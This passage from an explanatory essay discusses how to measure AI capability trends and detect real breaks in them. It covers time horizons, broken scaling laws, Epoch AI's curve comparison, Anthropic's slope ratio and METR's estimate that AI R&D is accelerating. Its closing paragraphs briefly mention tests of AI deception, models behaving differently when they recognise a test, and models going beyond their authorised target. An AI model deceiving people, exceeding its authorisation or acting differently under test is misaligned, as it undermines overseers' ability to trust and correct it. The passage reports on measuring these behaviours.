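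Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, since they at least measure something people care about, whatever their relation to intelligence. But he doubts that time horizons translate neatly into productivity. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from −20% to +20%. Even a meaningful unit can give an unreliable forecast. A commenter who likes revenue as a measure pointed out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

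Hours may also have a firmer basis as a unit than Lewis allows. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like the strength of an opponent. The formula h/(h + t) has this form, with the model's horizon h as one strength and the task's length t as the other. Doubling the horizon then doubles the odds of success on every task. However, this holds only if all models have the same slope, and METR estimates a separate slope for each. The resulting ratio scale also covers only success on METR's tasks, not ability in general.

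A scale fixed in advance can support forecasts even if its steps don't represent equal gains in ability. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay recommended taking the logarithm of the horizon, which produces a straight line. Lewis replied that this makes the chart easier to read but doesn't show that ability rises in a straight line. That is true, but a forecaster can predict the next horizon without settling that question. In the example with four models, continuing the pattern gives 16 hours on either chart, and this prediction can be checked against the next release. The curve can't show what a 16-hour horizon would mean for the economy.

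The forecaster still has to choose one definition of the horizon and keep it. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one analyst argues that METR's horizons probably grow exponentially when measured at a fixed success rate, but hyperbolically when measured relative to human performance. Only the hyperbolic curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

Rating difficulty independently of the models is the best answer to the shared-artefact objection. A reader of Vaintrob's essay recommends the General Scales framework behind ADeLe, which rates what each question demands before using models' results. METR measures difficulty by the time humans take to complete each task, which also doesn't depend on the models. New models therefore can't change the difficulty ratings of old tasks, although people still choose which tasks to add. Independent ratings alone don't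 guarantee that the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5.

Capability scales may eventually have equal steps, as temperature scales now do. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers using them disagreed, and scientists took a long time to develop a better scale by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis thinks this will be harder for AI because different measures produce curves with different overall shapes, and because AI has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

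For now, his objection defeats any claim that AI capability in general is accelerating unless the claim specifies a scale. It has less force against a claim about a named measure that stays true under reasonable changes of axis. Exponential growth in time horizons doesn't meet this standard for acceleration, because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A shortening doubling time does, because the curve bends upwards whether it is plotted in hours or in their logarithm. Someone could still find a scale that straightened the curve, but would need a reason to prefer it.

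## How to recognise a real break in a trend

A break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a curve that the earlier trend did not predict. When a new model scores well above the trend, the curve may have jumped once and then continued at its old slope, or it may have become steeper. The curve may also have been bending all along, so that a straight line was the wrong shape for it, or the score may be a fluke.

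### Jump, slope, shape or noise

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year. This invented example shows how far later models would lie above the old trend in each case:

| What happened | After 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 5 points | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The slope doubled | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| The curve was bending upwards | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
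| Noise | −1 | 5 | 1 | −2 |

A tester who had only the six-month model would see the same 5 points for a jump, a steeper slope and a fluke.

Running the test again, preferably with fresh questions, can rule out a lucky result on one set of questions, but ruling out a lucky training run requires another model. To establish a jump, testers need a well-measured old trend and at least two or three new models that stay above it by about the same amount.

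Detecting a change of slope takes time as well as models. If individual models typically stray 2 points from the trend, a new slope estimated from four models spread evenly over six months has a standard error of about 5.4 points a year. A doubling from 10 to 20 points a year would then be suggestive at best. Spreading the same four models evenly over a year would halve the standard error and make the doubling fairly clear.

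A change of shape takes the longest series to detect, because a gentle curve and a pair of straight lines can look nearly identical for years. The most useful test is to fit both to the early data and see which predicts the later data better. It also helps to name the suspected break date in advance, because an analyst who tries every date will tend to keep the one where noise exaggerates the change.

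### Why a break is hard to forecast

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves made of several power laws joined together:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the measured quantity, such as an error rate, and x is compute, data or model size. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its first slope on log-log axes. The symbol ∏ means the brackets for all the breaks are multiplied together. For each break, dᵢ is its position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is, with a small fᵢ giving a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus the constant a.

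Far below a break, its bracket is almost exactly 1 and has no visible effect. Far above it, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c), so the slope steepens from c₀ to c₀ + c. The next table shows how far one break lowers the error below the old power law, assuming that a is 0 and c is 1:

| Scale | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way to the break | nothing measurable | 9% |
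| Halfway to the break | 0.01% | 33% |
| At the break | 7% | 50% |
| Twice the scale of the break | 50% | 67% |

A gradual break is visible well in advance. With a sharp break, a model halfway to the break differs from the old trend by only one part in 10,000, which no ordinary benchmark could detect. Many different later trends therefore fit the early points equally well.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The curve broke at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only with results from runs that used at least 720. Noise was part of the problem, even though each point averaged more than 1,000 training runs. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed points from 415 examples upwards.

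The formula does well once the data reach the break. Of the five formulas tested, it extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14% and 10%. But with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding back the largest-scale points from the data available for fitting and checking which version predicts them best. A formula with one break has six constants and each further break adds three, which is a lot to estimate from a curve with one point per model generation.

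A single power law can be too simple even for loss curves, so *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss with the sum of two power laws and a floor. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting a single best-fitting curve, because extrapolations are uncertain even with a formula that allows for breaks.

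### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied the test of predicting later data to four measures of capability. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and mock AIME exams, and a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

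For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, where t is time and y is the score:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | A possible new slope |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
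| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow in proportion |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

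The choice of models can also make a trend appear to accelerate. If a company starts releasing small updates every month, a chart of record-breaking models may seem to speed up because it has more points. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of three developers, and two converted the records to daily values. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

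Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a straight line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so the data show both a jump and a steeper slope. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

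That uncertainty has a large effect on forecasts. Two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its new pace, whereas an exponential implies that it will keep speeding up. A forecaster also couldn't have drawn the second line before there were reasoning models to fit it to. Caballero and colleagues found the same limit with addition.

Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning model" isn't a clearly defined category. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and spent more compute on each answer. The study dates the change well but doesn't separate these causes.

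WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test had little statistical power and could have missed a moderate break.

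The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. The three results are also less independent than they look, because the capability index includes maths benchmarks and may share an artefact with METR's time horizons.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

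Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits its trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and calculates

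slope ratio = slope after the split / slope before the split

A ratio above 1 means the trend has become steeper. *Overview*, another page of the summary, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the split.

A single high score can produce most of that range. Anthropic later fitted a line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of schedule. Suppose that every earlier model lay exactly on the line, and that the second segment runs straight from the split to Mythos. Then

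slope ratio = 1 + J / (bT)

where J is the height above the old trend, b is the old slope and T is the time from the split to the new model, in years. A split two months before Mythos gives 3.6, six months gives 1.9, and a year gives 1.4. The model and its score are the same in all three cases.

Claude Opus 4.7, the next release after Mythos Preview, lay only about 1 point above the old line, within the usual error. That looks like evidence that the old trend had continued, but it didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's slope ratio counts only records and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos. Counting only records is reasonable for measuring the best available AI, but it means that a disappointing release can't lower the ratio directly. A second chart with all main releases, like one of Epoch AI's four datasets, would show both the record and the more ordinary models.

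AECI was also nearing its limit. Most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score less certain. At that point the data couldn't show whether progress had jumped or sped up.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

Later models strengthened the case for a change of slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

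METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

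Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

One dispute is whether a single jump at Mythos explains the public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that it might explain the data on released models, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

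*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one, which also fits the points quite well. Changing the slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos gives a ratio of 1.69. These lines were fitted by eye to a few points with wide error bars, but they show that the size of the slope change depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump. Part of the apparent doubling of the slope may be a one-off gain.

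These differences matter because Anthropic has a safety threshold based on the rate of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it. The AECI estimate is compatible with that, but its interval extends well below 2. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

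### Rival causes

Even a well-established break doesn't show what caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed the Mythos result in April to advances by human researchers. Both explanations could be right if human ideas started the acceleration and AI now sustains it.

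Faster growth in training compute seems unlikely to be the main cause. METR, which saw the internal figures, says it is confident of this. But as dprkay notes, compute could still explain part of the jump. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, and Opus 4.7 may have used less compute than the trend would predict. The two models would then differ partly in size, and a line drawn through both would mix two effects.

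Cotra calculates how much AI-assisted research would have to speed up algorithmic progress to double the growth rate of capability. She treats capability as the product of training compute and a multiplier for better algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each previously supplied half the growth, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

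Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra's simple model treats labour and experimental compute as equally important. In that model, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, which she raises to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's earlier studies of software engineers, which used older models, found no consistent gain. Without a direct measurement on current research work, the self-reports are weak evidence.

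*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of LessWrong comments, offers a less dramatic explanation. On the public index, progress at the frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the whole change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their progress also sped up about twofold. Each company may therefore have sped up once, for the same reason, with large-scale reinforcement learning benefiting Anthropic later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI-assisted research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

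This would also help explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. But a baseline that includes OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 would also lower the ratio.

Combining data from several companies can produce an acceleration that no single company shows. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. Leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's. Anyone who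 finds a break in an industry-wide curve should check whether it also appears within a single company.

The next few releases should help separate these explanations. If reinforcement learning merely arrived late at Anthropic, the company's trend should stay roughly straight at the new slope. If AI-assisted research is the cause and its effect compounds, the slope should keep rising, and other developers with similar agents should see the same. dprkay suspects that the slope was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, which would favour compounding, but the data are too noisy to establish this.

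Benchmark choice could still explain part of the result. Most of the benchmarks in AECI are private, and some outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public index. But nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's late-2025 break in the public index as well, so private benchmarks probably don't explain all of it.

Unreleased models raise a timing problem because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. On a trend of 13.6 points a year, dating a model three months earlier moves it 3.4 points above the line with no change in its score. If an analyst used release dates for old models and internal dates for new ones, the curve would bend upwards even if progress had not sped up. Leaving unreleased models out risks the opposite error, because a company that starts holding back its best models will appear to slow down. The fairest approach would be to date every model by the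 same event, such as the end of training, and publish the result with and without the unreleased ones.

### A checklist for a credible break

These cases suggest five checks:

- More than one new model departs from the trend. Mythos Preview failed this check in April, and the models METR added later improved the case.
- The tester fixed the scale, the tasks, the rule for including models and the likely break date beforehand.
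- The tester ran old models again under the same conditions as the new ones. Otherwise a better scaffold or a larger budget can pass for a better model.
- An independent metric shows the same break. When Anthropic reported a leap in hacking ability, for example, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was indeed a major advance at building exploits.
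- A comparison ability stayed on its old trend, though it had room to rise. If every score jumps at once, the test conditions may have changed.

Few real datasets pass all five. This is how the three abilities compare:

| Check | Reasoning depth | Tool use, by time horizon | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several new models | Few on any one measure | Yes | Few on any one test |
| Scale and test fixed | No | Mostly, with a change of tasks in 2026 | No |
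| Old models retested | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Independent metric | Only for maths in general | Yes, but with possible shared artefacts | No |
| Comparison ability | None | WeirdML, with little statistical power | None |

Of the three, only the time horizon has enough data to support the claim of a break, and only for the speed-up that began in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. On a logarithmic axis, the line since 2024 is therefore 2.1 times as steep as before, close to the lower end of Epoch AI's range for reasoning models. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans is unlikely to have created the break, since ErnestScribbler found that it hardly affects the doubling time.

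It isn't clear that tool skill caused the break, though. The mathematics index also sped up, which suggests a broader improvement in reasoning. A further break in 2026 would also be hard to establish from the old task collection, which had too few long tasks by then, so Understanding AI couldn't tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. METR's newer tasks help, but many older models must be tested on them before anyone can compare slopes across the change.

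Reasoning depth has promising measures but no long series of results. Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions cover several generations, but the size of any jump depends heavily on which facts the questions use. His four-hop questions can't serve as the comparison ability because they were too hard to show a small improvement. For written reasoning, Sinha and colleagues compared only models available at one time. Telling a break from ordinary progress would require running the same task on several successive models from each developer.

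Deception has the least data, partly because scores on many tests start at zero or soon reach the maximum. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in Hagendorff's burglar scenario may have been real, but later deception games were too easy to show what happened next. Developers often change their tests for unasked deception between reports, and an apparent break can also arise solely because a model recognises the test. OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their authorised target found a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with. To look for a break, testers would need results on the same test from at least three models before the suspected date and three after it, because a straight line fits any two points.
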